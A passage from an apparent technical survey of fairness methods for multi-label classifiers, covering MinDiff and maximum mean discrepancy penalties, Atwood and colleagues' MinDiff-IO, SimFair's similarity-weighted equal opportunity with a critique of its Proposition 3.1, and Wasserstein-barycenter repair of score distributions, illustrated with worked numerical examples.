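Developers can't train an OR rule directly, so Atwood and colleagues penalise unfairness in each component. They compute the penalties only on comments that are harmless on every label. Their method adapts MinDiff, a penalty Google developed for classifiers that predict a single label.

### MinDiff and the maximum mean discrepancy

Training normally minimises prediction error. MinDiff adds a second term:

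loss = prediction error + λ · D(a, b)

D(a, b) measures how much the classifier's scores for harmless comments differ between groups a and b, and λ sets how much this difference counts relative to accuracy. If the two score distributions were identical, any threshold would flag the same share of harmless comments in both groups, so the false positive rates would be equal.

*Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (Prost and Beutel, 2020) gives practical reasons for this design. Google often doesn't know which group a user belongs to, so it can't set a separate threshold for each group. MinDiff needs group labels only during training, and only for a small share of the examples. Google had also tried adversarial training, in which a second model tries to guess the group from the first model's output, but the classifiers broke down too often.

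The first version of MinDiff penalised the correlation between a comment's score and its group, but correlation can miss important differences between the groups' scores. Suppose half of the harmless comments about group A score 0.3 and half score 0.5, while 80% of those about group B score 0.35 and 20% score 0.6. Both groups have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correlation is zero. But a threshold of 0.55 would hide none of the harmless comments about group A and 20% of those about group B.

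Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced the correlation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, had developed this measure to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. It is the largest difference between the two averages of f, for any function f in a chosen class F:

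MMD = max over f in F of (average of f(x) in group a − average of f(y) in group b)

If F contained only the function f(x) = x, the MMD would compare only the mean scores. With a richer class of smooth functions, it also detects differences in the shape of the score distributions. Gretton and colleagues prove that for some classes, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Computing the MMD doesn't require a search through these functions, because its square has a simple formula:

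MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 · average of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are scores from group a, y and y′ are scores from group b, and k measures how similar two scores are. A common choice for k is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²), which is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them. With l = 0.1, the example above gives 0.509 + 0.681 − 0.781 = 0.409, so the MMD detects the difference that the correlation missed.

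Prost and colleagues compared the two penalties on census data, where a small network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate, and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. The correlation penalty couldn't reduce this gap below 2 points, while the MMD penalty reduced it to less than 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%. In one of Google's production classifiers, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with the MMD penalty.

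One weakness is that MinDiff's penalty, the square of the MMD, is tiny when the groups differ only in rare errors. Suppose 1% of harmless comments in one group and 2% in the other score 0.9, and all the rest score 0.1. Harmless comments in the second group are then twice as likely to be false positives, but MMD² is only 0.0002. Closing such a gap may take a large λ, which also increases the penalty on differences among low scores that never lead to a flag.

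### One penalty for every label and group

The obvious way to extend MinDiff to a forum with several labels is to add a penalty for every combination of label t and group m:

loss = prediction error + λ Σₜ Σₘ R(t, m)

R(t, m) compares the scores that classifier t gives to members and non-members of group m, using only comments with Yₜ = 0. This targets equal opportunity for each label separately.

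Training uses small batches, and few examples have group labels. If 1% of comments have them, a batch of 256 contains fewer than three on average, too few to compare two distributions. MinDiff therefore adds examples with group labels to every batch from a dedicated data stream.

Each penalty needs its own stream, because a comment can be a negative case for one label and a positive case for another. Three labels and four groups require 12 streams, and a filter with 1,000 rules and two groups would need 2,000. For T labels and |G| groups, the batch size grows in proportion to T × |G|, and training slows accordingly.

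Using very few examples per stream is a poor way to save time because it inflates the penalty. The formula that Prost and colleagues use compares each score with itself as well as with the others, which Gretton and colleagues point out biases the estimate upwards. For example, if both groups have the same score distribution and two random scores have an average similarity of 0.5, ten examples from each group give an expected penalty of 0.1 instead of zero.

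### Task-overconditioning

Atwood and colleagues' first change is to compute every penalty on comments with Y = 0, which are negative on all labels. They call this task-overconditioning, because each classifier's penalty also depends on the true values of the other labels. All the classifiers use the same harmless comments, so the forum needs four streams instead of twelve, and the filter with 1,000 rules needs two instead of 2,000.

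The change also brings the penalties closer to what the forum wants to equalise. Harmful comments no longer count towards a classifier's false positive rate, so they can't hide a difference in how often it flags each group's harmless comments, as they did in the earlier insult classifier example.

This trick works for false positives but is harder to apply to missed harmful comments. MinDiff can target missed cases, and *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) describes a version that compares scores among truly positive cases. But under the OR rule, a comment is harmful if any label applies. The insult classifier should give a low score to a comment that is toxic but not insulting, so forcing its scores to match across all harmful comments could make it worse at detecting insults.

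### Group-interleaving

The second change, group-interleaving, draws one group at random at each training step and computes the penalties for that group only. Together with overconditioning, this reduces the extra data to a single stream, however many labels and groups there are. Atwood and colleagues call the combined method MinDiff-IO.

They describe the interleaved loss as equal in expectation to the loss that covers all groups. If every group is equally likely and M is the one drawn, this holds only up to a factor of |G|:

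E[R(t, M)] = (1/|G|) Σₘ R(t, m)

With four groups and the same λ, the average penalty is therefore a quarter as strong. Multiplying λ by four corrects this. The factor of four doesn't affect comparisons that try many values of λ, but a team that added interleaving to an existing system without adjusting λ would get less fairness than it expected. The printed formula for MinDiff-IO also leaves out λ and the sum over labels, probably by mistake.

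### What Lemma 4.3 guarantees

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that every classifier has equal false positive rates on harmless comments:

P(Ŷₜ = 1 | G = a, Y = 0) = P(Ŷₜ = 1 | G = b, Y = 0) for every label t.

Lemma 4.3 shows that the overall decision then satisfies equal opportunity, provided that no two classifiers ever flag the same comment. The proof is short:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = 0) = Σₜ P(Ŷₜ = 1 | G = a, Y = 0)
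= Σₜ P(Ŷₜ = 1 | G = b, Y = 0)
= P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = 0)

The first line holds because the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The second line replaces each rate for group a with the equal rate for group b, and the third line adds the rates up again.

Atwood and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is very restrictive, since one comment can be toxic, insulting and an identity attack. But a weaker assumption is enough, because the proof uses only harmless comments. The classifiers can all flag a toxic insult as long as no two of them flag the same harmless comment. The converse of the lemma is false, because the overall rates can also match when gaps on different labels cancel out.

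When mistakes do coincide, overconditioning does not protect against differences in overlap between groups. Each penalty compares one classifier's scores between groups and does not measure how those scores combine with the other classifiers' scores. As in the earlier example with two classifiers, every penalty could therefore be zero while the forum hid one group's harmless comments twice as often as the other's, and raising λ would not help.

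A more direct option would be to apply MinDiff to the largest component score. With one threshold for all classifiers, as in DuoGuard, this score determines the overall decision. Matching its distribution on harmless comments across groups would equalise the overall false positive rates regardless of overlap. The largest score changes gradually with the component scores, unlike the yes-or-no decision, so it can be used in training. However, the components have to be trained together, which may be impossible if different teams own them. Atwood and colleagues did not test this option.

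### Results on Civil Comments

The public experiment used the forum's three labels, the four groups listed earlier and a very small network. The network converted each comment into 1,000 numbers that recorded its words but not their order, and passed them through one hidden layer of 64 units.

Atwood and colleagues compared ordinary MinDiff on each component, MinDiff-IO on each component, and direct remediation on the merged OR label. They trained five models for each value of λ and plotted the gap in overall false positive rates against ROC AUC, the chance that a random harmful comment scores higher than a random harmless one.

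For all four groups, both component methods had a higher ROC AUC than direct training at the same level of fairness. Ordinary MinDiff and MinDiff-IO performed about equally well, so the method that needs less computation showed no visible loss in performance here.

Direct training did worse, which is a little surprising because it targets the overall decision and so takes overlap into account. Atwood and colleagues don't explain this result. One possible reason is that the merged label contains less information, since it marks a comment as harmful without recording why. If so, training components might have less of an advantage with modern language models, which can already distinguish an insult from an identity attack without training on these labels. The result also suggests that overlap didn't differ much between the groups in this dataset, although the experiment didn't measure it.

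In the results for individual labels, improving fairness didn't always reduce accuracy. The Black and the gay or lesbian groups, which had large gaps at the start, showed a clear trade-off. For the female and transgender groups, the gaps were small, and a weak penalty gave the best results on both fairness and performance. A separate λ for each penalty might therefore work better than a single one, but Atwood and colleagues note that this would make tuning much more complicated.

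### Results on a product-policy filter

The second experiment used the commercial policy filter, which has 10 to 1,000 rules. Two groups had elevated false positive rates. The table gives each result relative to the system without a penalty.

| Method | Training steps per second | Precision–recall score | False positive ratio, group 1 | False positive ratio, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
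| One penalty per label and group | too slow to run | – | – | – |
| With overconditioning | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| With overconditioning and interleaving | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The false positive ratio is a group's overall false positive rate divided by that of a baseline population. MinDiff-IO reduced it by 35% for one group and 17% for the other, while the precision–recall score fell by 4%. That score averages how well each rule's classifier finds violations without flagging acceptable items, so it doesn't show how well the combined filter performs.

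Atwood and colleagues withheld the absolute values, so it's unclear how much unfairness remained. If group 1's false positive rate was originally five times the baseline rate, it would still be 3.25 times as high after training. If it was originally 1.5 times as high, the two rates would now be almost equal.

Interleaving made training steps faster. With overconditioning alone, a step took about 67% longer than it did without a penalty. With interleaving added, it took about 16% longer. The paper reports only speed per step, and the saving in total training time may be smaller, because each group contributes to only about half of the steps and training might need more of them.

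Group 2 did slightly worse with interleaving (0.83 against 0.79). The table has no error bars, so the difference may be due to chance. It could also come from the weaker average penalty, because an unchanged λ would count half as much with two groups.

The strongest evidence for the method in this experiment is that it made training possible. The plain version was too slow to run, so the experiment can't show whether it would have been fairer or more accurate.

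### When harmless examples are scarce

Overconditioning needs comments that are harmless on every label, and Atwood and colleagues warn that it may stop working when violations are common. Adding labels also tends to leave fewer such comments. If each of 100 labels independently flagged 1% of comments, about 37% of comments would be harmless on every label. At 5% per label, only about 0.6% would be. Real violations tend to occur together, which leaves more harmless comments, but a long list of fairly common labels could still leave very few.

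Splitting the harmless examples by group leaves even fewer in each group. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited a classifier that sorts TikTok videos into one safe and three harmful classes. They merged the harmful classes into a single "flag" outcome and compared error rates by language on 790 test clips. Of the 74 clips with no identifiable language, only 12 were safe. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of those 12 and 4 of the 46 safe English clips, a gap of 8 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

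This was an audit of a multi-class system, but a training penalty based on twelve clips would be just as unreliable. Subasi and Chudziak did find a significant difference before classification, where they could use all the clips. A limit on text length cut more from Vietnamese clips than from English ones.

A shortage of examples would also limit any extension to intersectional subgroups, which Atwood and colleagues left out. With interleaving, a forum could treat all fifteen non-empty combinations of its four groups as separate groups without slowing each step. But each combination would then appear in only one step in fifteen, and some would have hardly any examples. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* describes a version of MinDiff for overlapping groups that matches each subgroup's scores to an average distribution. This avoids comparing every pair of subgroups but still requires enough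 examples from each one.

### Other penalties and later corrections

Atwood and colleagues tested only MinDiff, but suggest that overconditioning and interleaving could work with other training methods. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a penalty based on a different distance between distributions. In their analysis of normally distributed predictions, this distance has a tighter bound than the MMD. The penalty also extends to several sensitive attributes. But a better distance wouldn't solve the overlap problem if it still compared one classifier's scores at a time.

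FairMT, Hu and colleagues' multi-task method that gives more weight to the tasks with the worst violations, has a similar limitation. It computes each task's false positive rates on that task's own negative cases, so its penalties can include comments that are harmful for another reason. Overconditioning would exclude those comments.

Another approach is to leave the original classifier alone and correct its scores afterwards. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, train a small correction c(x) that they add to the original score:

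f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + c(x)

The correction minimises the distance from the original scores plus λ times a fairness penalty, such as MinDiff's. For a family of simple models that includes linear regression, this provably has the same solution as retraining the whole model with the penalty. In linear regression, any model's squared error equals the best-fitting model's squared error plus the squared distance between the two models' predictions, so staying close to the best-fitting model is the same as keeping the error low.

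The method also worked well with neural networks, for which there is no such proof. A simple linear correction achieved about the same trade-off between fairness and error as full MinDiff training. On census data, computing the whole trade-off curve took 11.7 minutes instead of 85.4. The correction also did much better when few examples had group labels, because full MinDiff training tended to overfit the fairness penalty to those examples.

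Ţifrea and colleagues suggest that such corrections could help when fixing each component separately doesn't make the whole system fair, but none of their experiments combines several labels. A forum could try adding a correction to its largest component score, which would address overlap without retraining any component. The forum wouldn't need to know a comment's group when deciding whether to hide it.

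*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) tests both approaches on toxicity classifiers built from PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. The prompt combined several labels into one yes-or-no question by listing insults and identity attacks as kinds of toxicity. The false positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews were 1.89 and 1.48 times the rate for comments about Christians, respectively.

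Asking the model to be fair helped little, and both rates stayed about 40% above the rate for comments about Christians. A FRAPPÉ-type correction improved fairness with little loss of performance. MinDiff generally did even better when the researchers could train a classifier on the language model's internal activations. These results suggest that MinDiff remains useful for classifiers built on language models, but they cover only a single label.

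*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the OR rule is the right target for recommender systems. The rule treats an item as good if it is good in any one respect, whereas large platforms typically rank items by a weighted sum of predictions. People may also value the predicted outcomes differently. Suppose one job advert has a 0.8 chance of a click and a 0.2 chance of an application, and another has the reverse. One group gives clicks a weight of 0.8 and applications 0.2, and the other group does the opposite. Ranking by the first group's weights gives everyone the first advert, which has a value of 0.68 to the first group and 0.32 to the second, even though every prediction is accurate.

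One method adjusts the weights instead of retraining the components. It tries a set of weights, measures the total benefit to users and how equally the groups share it, and uses a statistical model to choose the next set. In tests on three public datasets and one synthetic one, with simulated differences in preferences, it generally found better combinations of benefit and equality than random search or a method that considered only total benefit.

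The objection to the OR rule doesn't apply to a forum that hides every comment with at least one flag. Such a forum could still use the same kind of search to set its classifiers' thresholds, measuring each group's overall false positive rate after every trial. Those measurements would include the effect of overlapping errors, which separate penalties on each classifier miss.

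## Fairness conditioned on combinations of labels

Sometimes the outcome that matters is a particular combination of labels. An applicant for two part-time jobs may need offers for both. Checking fairness for each job separately doesn't show whether men and women who deserve both offers are equally likely to get both.

SimFair, the 2023 training method by Liu and colleagues, addresses cases like this. It starts from an advantaged label set, a combination of labels that represents a favourable outcome, such as "offered both position A and position B". The word "advantaged" refers to the outcome, not to a demographic group. With S for the true label set, Ŝ for the predicted one and s* for the advantaged one, equal opportunity becomes

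P(Ŝ = s | G = a, S = s*) = P(Ŝ = s | G = b, S = s*) for every label set s.

Among applicants who deserve both offers, the chance of getting both must be the same in every group, and so must the chances of getting only A, only B or neither. The definition compares whole predicted label sets, as the label powerset does, but only among people who share a particular true label set.

For the comment forum, the favourable label set is "none", so the definition would require each predicted label set to be equally common among harmless comments about every group. This would equalise the overall false positive rate and the rate for each label across groups, so differences in overlap could no longer cause a gap. However, a developer has to estimate these probabilities from data, and SimFair does so with a simpler quantity.

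### Why rare label sets give unreliable estimates

SimFair estimates the violation of equal opportunity from the model's scores. A score is the probability the model gives to one label, and the classifier predicts the label if its score is at least 0.5. SimFair averages each label's score over the people in each group whose true label set is s*. The violation is the Euclidean distance between the two groups' averages. For example, with two labels, if the averages differ by 0.03 on one label and 0.04 on the other, the violation is 0.05.

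Each average is a sum divided by the number of people in that group with the advantaged label set. The average is unstable when there are few such people and undefined when there are none. This problem is worse during training because the penalty is computed on small batches. In the experiments, one label set had 297 examples in a training set of about 34,000, so a batch of 128 would contain about one of them on average. If these examples were split equally between the two groups, only about 18% of batches would contain at least one from each group, and the rest would allow no comparison.

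Small samples also tend to make disparities look larger than they are. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show this for several common disparity measures. For two groups with independent samples, their result for the variance implies

expected squared gap = true squared gap + σₐ² + σ_b²,

where σₐ and σ_b are the standard errors of the two groups' averages. Noise can push an estimate up or down, but squaring or taking the absolute value turns both kinds of error into a positive gap. Averaging over repeated experiments doesn't remove this bias.

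### Weighting people by similarity

SimFair gets more data by including people whose label sets resemble the advantaged one. It measures resemblance with the Jaccard score, the number of labels that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A person with label set s receives the weight

w(s) = exp(γ(Jaccard(s, s*) − 1)).

The parameter γ sets how quickly the weight falls as the label sets become less similar. If the advantaged set is offers for A and B, someone with only an offer for A has a Jaccard score of 1/2, and someone with offers for A, B and C has a score of 2/3.

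| True label set | Jaccard score | Weight, γ = 0.1 | Weight, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 5 | Weight, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 2/3 | 0.967 | 0.717 | 0.189 | 0.036 |
| A only | 1/2 | 0.951 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.007 |
| C only | 0 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

SimFair then requires the weighted average score for each label to be the same in every group. As γ approaches 0, every weight approaches 1, which leaves SimFair's version of demographic parity, a comparison of unweighted average scores that ignores the true labels. As γ grows, all weights except those for the advantaged set approach 0, which leaves its version of equal opportunity. Liu and colleagues prove that the SimFair violation converges to the demographic parity violation in the first case and to the equal opportunity violation in the second.

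The rarer the advantaged set is, the larger γ has to be. Suppose 1% of people have it and everyone else's labels are completely different. That 1% gets 99.6% of the total weight at γ = 10, 60% at γ = 5, and only 2.7% at γ = 1. If only 0.05% of people have the set, they get about 7% of the weight at γ = 5, so the estimate mostly describes other people. A larger γ would correct this but bring back the shortage of data.

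Pooling can also make SimFair penalise a perfect classifier, whereas equal opportunity always permits one, as Hardt and colleagues stress. Suppose half of one group deserves both offers and half deserves only A, while in the other group the shares are 20% and 80%. A perfect classifier scores everyone 1 or 0 for offer B. At γ = 1, the weighted averages for B are 0.62 and 0.29, so the penalty would push the classifier towards making mistakes. At γ = 10, they are 0.99 and 0.97, and the problem almost disappears.

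The Jaccard score works poorly for the forum. A harmless comment has no labels, so every harmful comment scores 0 against it, whether it has one label or three. Two harmless comments score 0/0, which needs a special rule. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of similarity open, so the forum could instead count how many labels two comments agree on, including labels that both lack. But this would add harmful comments to the comparison, which Atwood and colleagues designed overconditioning to avoid. Harmless comments are usually plentiful enough that the forum would not need to add harmful ones.

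### Experiments on Adult and Credit

Liu and colleagues found no existing work on fair multi-label classification, so they adapted two standard datasets. Adult contains 48,842 US census records. Its labels were income, type of employer and occupation, which formed 152 label sets, and the groups were people aged 25 to 44 and everyone else. Credit contains 30,000 records. Its labels were payment default and education level, which formed 13 label sets, and the groups were defined by gender.

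They first tested how well each method estimates a violation when data are scarce. They trained a model without a fairness penalty, took the most common label set as the advantaged one, and deleted most of its examples. The table gives the averages over ten repetitions on the Adult dataset.

| Share of the advantaged set kept | Plain estimate | Weighted, γ = 5 | Weighted, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
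| 100% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

With 5% of the set left, the plain estimate rose from 0.17 to 0.27, while the weighted estimate at γ = 5 was 0.15. Lum and colleagues' analysis predicts the direction of this rise. But with 10% left, the plain estimate was still right on average and the weighted one was too low. The weighted estimate moves towards the demographic parity violation, which was about 0.10, as people outside the advantaged set gain influence. Its good result at 5% may therefore be partly due to this downward pull offsetting the upward effect of noise. On Credit, the violation was only 0.03 to begin with. With 5% left, the plain estimate was 0.05 and the weighted one at γ = 5 was 0.03.

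The next test used the estimates as penalties in training a neural network that already accounts for correlations between pairs of labels. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues chose the most common label set and a rare one that still had enough test examples to measure, meaning more than 100 for Adult and at least 10 for Credit. The table shows the equal opportunity violation on the test data, again averaged over ten runs.

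| Advantaged label set | No penalty | Plain equal opportunity penalty | Demographic parity penalty | SimFair, γ = 1 | SimFair, γ = 5 | SimFair, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, largest | 0.161 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Adult, 18th largest | 0.095 | 0.066 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Credit, largest | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Credit, 9th largest | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.197 |

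The weights made the most difference for Adult's 18th largest set, where the plain penalty cut the violation from 0.095 to 0.066 and SimFair at γ = 10 cut it to 0.027. For the largest sets, where data were plentiful, the plain penalty worked about as well as SimFair. In a further experiment on Adult that compared racial groups instead of age groups, the violation for the 18th largest set fell from 0.101 to 0.090 with the plain penalty and to 0.006 with SimFair at γ = 10.

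On Credit's small set, the plain penalty had no effect, and SimFair reduced the violation only slightly, from 0.241 to about 0.19. The demographic parity penalty reached 0.202, so most of that improvement didn't depend on similarity. The set had only 33 training examples, which suggests about 14 in the test data. If seven men and seven women had scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, their averages on a single label would typically differ by about 0.1 by chance. Part of the remaining 0.19 is therefore probably noise that no training penalty could remove.

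Strengthening the fairness penalty reduced accuracy by different amounts depending on how Liu and colleagues measured it. The F1 score fell little when they pooled all labels or averaged over people, but fell more when they averaged over labels. Averaging over labels gives a rare label as much influence as a common one, so the model may have become worse at predicting rare labels. When they made the penalty extremely strong and disregarded accuracy, SimFair stayed more stable than the plain penalty as the advantaged set shrank, though it also failed eventually.

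The experiments differ considerably from the example of the job applicant who needs two offers. Liu and colleagues chose the "advantaged" sets by size, so belonging to one isn't necessarily a favourable outcome. The added labels also can't combine freely, because each person in the data has one occupation and one education level. The results show that similar label sets can help when data are scarce, but the experiments don't test a decision that depends on several outcomes at once.

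### Equal average scores don't guarantee equal decisions

SimFair defines fairness in terms of predicted labels, but its penalty and test results use average scores. It tries to connect the two with Proposition 3.1, which states that if every group has the same average scores among people with the advantaged label set, the predicted labels are independent of the group, as the definition requires. SimFair makes the same claim for demographic parity, with the averages taken over all people.

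The proposition is false for the classifiers that Liu and colleagues use. Suppose that, among people who deserve a job offer, half of group A have a score of 0.4 and half have 0.8, while everyone in group B has 0.6. Both groups average 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.5, half of group A and all of group B get an offer.

The error is in one step of the proof in the paper's Appendix B. The proof correctly writes a group's chance of a prediction as an average over the inputs x of its members. It then replaces the chance that the classifier predicts a label for x with the score g(x). That would be right if the system drew its decisions at random, so that a score of 0.2 led to an offer 20% of the time. Both groups in the example would then have a 50% chance of an offer. But a classifier with a threshold never makes an offer at 0.2 and always makes one at 0.8, so the chance is 0 or 1 whatever the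 score.

The average score is related to decisions in a weaker way. It equals the share of people at or above a threshold t, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

E[score] = ∫₀¹ P(score ≥ t) dt.

The gap in average scores is therefore the signed gap in decisions, averaged over all thresholds. In the first example, group A's offer rate is 50 percentage points lower than group B's for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, and 50 points higher for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8. These gaps cancel out in the average, but an employer uses only one threshold, so its offer rates can still differ by 50 points.

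Equal decisions don't require equal averages either. If everyone in one group scores 0.6 and everyone in the other scores 0.9, they all get an offer, but SimFair would still penalise the difference of 0.3.

Drawing decisions at random would fix the proof for each label separately, but not for combinations of labels. Suppose two groups of people who deserve both offers have these scores for A and B.

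| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| The other half | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Average score for each offer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share offered both jobs | 50% | 0% |
| Share offered at least one job | 50% | 100% |

For each offer, the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average, so each job goes to half of each group. Yet nobody in group B gets both offers, which is the outcome the advantaged label set was supposed to protect. If the employer instead drew each decision independently at random, 34% of group A and 16% of group B would get both. The OR rule has the same overlap problem.

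SimFair's penalty therefore controls one weighted average per label in each group. It doesn't control how scores spread around that average, how many people pass the threshold, or how often high scores for different labels go to the same person. The true labels determine who counts in the comparison, but the comparison is made one label at a time. The proof that SimFair approaches equal opportunity for large γ has the same limitation, because it also defines the violation by average scores.

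How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, tested a penalty on average scores for a single label. On Adult, it reduced the gap between men's and women's average scores from 25.9 to 1.3 percentage points, but the gap in decisions fell only from 21.8 to 15.6. On ACS-Income, a newer and much larger census dataset, the same penalty reduced the decision gap from 9.1 to 2.1 points. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, had warned that a model can satisfy a simplified fairness constraint and be surprisingly unfair.

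These findings make SimFair's figures hard to interpret. The fall from 0.095 to 0.027 on Adult means that average scores became more alike for people with a rare label set, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much the decisions changed. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) later compared SimFair with other methods on celebrity faces and chest X-rays, and found that SimFair could reach low unfairness only with a substantial loss of accuracy. The comparison used only the penalty on average scores, without the similarity weights, so it doesn't test SimFair's main idea.

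The weights don't depend on the faulty proposition, so a developer could combine them with a stricter comparison. For example, the developer could replace the difference in averages with a weighted maximum mean discrepancy, computed on each person's full list of scores, so that the penalty also covers how scores for different labels combine. But comparing joint distributions takes more data than comparing averages, and a shortage of data was the reason for using weights.

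## Making the whole output distribution equal across groups

A forum that satisfies a fairness criterion under the OR rule can stop satisfying it after changing a threshold or switching to a weighted sum of scores. Li and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't depend on the rule, which is to adjust a trained model's scores until every combination of scores is equally common in every group.

### Why equal score distributions cover every rule

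For T labels, a model gives each input a list of T scores, f = (f₁, …, f_T). Distributional parity requires the whole list to have the same distribution in every group:

P(f ∈ C | G = a) = P(f ∈ C | G = b) for every set C of possible score lists.

This extends demographic parity from yes-or-no predictions to scores, so it ignores the true labels.

Its main attraction is that it carries over to any decision based on the scores. Take a rule r that turns a score list into an outcome, and let C be the set of lists for which the outcome is "hide". Then

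P(r(f) = hide | G = a) = P(f ∈ C | G = a) = P(f ∈ C | G = b) = P(r(f) = hide | G = b).

The same argument works for every other outcome. The forum could use an OR, an AND, a weighted sum or a different penalty for each label set, and it could change the rule later without losing demographic parity. The rule can also involve a coin toss with the same odds for everyone. But the proof fails if the rule uses anything besides the scores and the coin toss, such as a different threshold for each group or the number of complaints about a comment.

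No condition weaker than distributional parity guarantees equal acceptance rates under every rule. Some rules accept an input only if each score is at or below its own threshold. The acceptance rates of these AND rules, taken over all possible thresholds, completely determine the joint distribution of the scores. Groups with equal rates under all of them must therefore satisfy distributional parity.

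Li and colleagues give the example of a college that gives each applicant two scores, one for how likely they are to accept an offer and one for how likely they are to complete the degree. Each score has the same distribution in both groups. Yet when the college requires more than 0.45 on the first score and more than 0.6 on the second, it admits students from only one group. The made-up numbers below show the same effect.

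| | Chance of accepting | Chance of completing | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of group A | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Other half of group A | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| Half of group B | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| Other half of group B | 0.4 | 0.8 | No |

### Repairing one score at a time

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters*, equalise the distribution of each score separately. Their method finds a person's percentile within their own group, looks up the score at that percentile in every group, and averages those scores:

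new score = Σₛ pₛ Qₛ(percentile),

where pₛ is group s's share of the population and Qₛ gives the score at each percentile of group s. If the 70th percentile is 0.5 in one group and 0.7 in another of equal size, everyone at the 70th percentile gets 0.6. People keep their order within their own group.

They tested the method on COMPAS, a set of records on 6,172 US criminal defendants, with one score for reoffending and one for violent reoffending. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between racial groups, at any score threshold, in the share of people below it. The repair reduced this gap from 28.9 to about 5 percentage points for both scores. The ROC AUC fell from 0.742 to 0.727 for reoffending and from 0.686 to 0.649 for violent reoffending.

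In the test data, a decision that compares one of these scores with a threshold can therefore differ between the groups by only about 5 points. This limit doesn't apply to decisions that combine the scores. In the admissions example, each score already has the same distribution in both groups, so the method changes nothing and the college still admits half of group A and nobody from group B.

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier suggest that future work repair all the tasks together, but they expect that no similarly simple formula exists, because theirs relies on percentiles. A list of scores has no single percentile, since one applicant can be ahead of another on the first score and behind on the second.

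### Moving the groups to a common distribution

Li and colleagues replace percentiles with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. The squared Wasserstein distance between two groups is the smallest average squared distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

In the admissions example, the matching with the smallest average squared distance pairs group A's (0.6, 0.8) with group B's (0.4, 0.8), and A's (0.4, 0.4) with B's (0.6, 0.4). This matching is called the optimal transport map. Each pair differs by 0.2 on one score, so its squared distance is 0.04. The opposite matching would change the second score by 0.4, giving a squared distance of 0.16 for each pair.

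The barycenter is a kind of average distribution. It is the distribution ν that minimises

Σₛ pₛ W²(νₛ, ν),

where νₛ is group s's distribution and W is the Wasserstein distance. With two groups of equal size, the barycenter lies halfway between the matched pairs, so half of its scores are (0.5, 0.8) and half are (0.5, 0.4). The repair moves every applicant to the barycenter along the optimal transport map. The college then admits half of each group, because 0.5 and 0.8 are both above its thresholds.

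Li and colleagues prove that no other repair achieves exact parity with a smaller mean squared change in the scores. The proof assumes that scores vary continuously, so that no single combination of scores has a positive probability. They measure unfairness by this minimum mean squared change. In the example, every applicant moves by 0.1, so the unfairness is 0.1², or 0.01.

Parity doesn't determine how many people benefit. If the college had required a 0.55 chance of accepting, it would have admitted half of group A before the repair and nobody from either group afterwards.

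A developer can also make a partial repair. If f* is the original score list and f₀ the fully repaired one, the formula

f_α = √α · f* + (1 − √α) · f₀

leaves a fraction α of the original unfairness. The square root appears because unfairness is a squared distance. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), the same formula for a single score moves each group 1 − √α of the way to the barycenter, which leaves √α of the distance and therefore α of its square. The first steps are cheap. At α = 0.36, the repair removes 64% of the unfairness, but the mean squared change in scores is only 0.4² = 16% of what full parity requires.

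But a partial repair may not change any decisions. At α = 0.36, group A's first score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 and group B's 0.4 becomes 0.44. The college's threshold is 0.45, so it still admits half of group A and nobody from group B. The Wasserstein distance measures how far scores would have to move, while an admissions gap depends on how many people are on each side of a threshold. The guarantee for every rule therefore requires exact parity, or at least a limit on how much the probability of any set of score lists can differ between groups.

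### Estimating the repair from data

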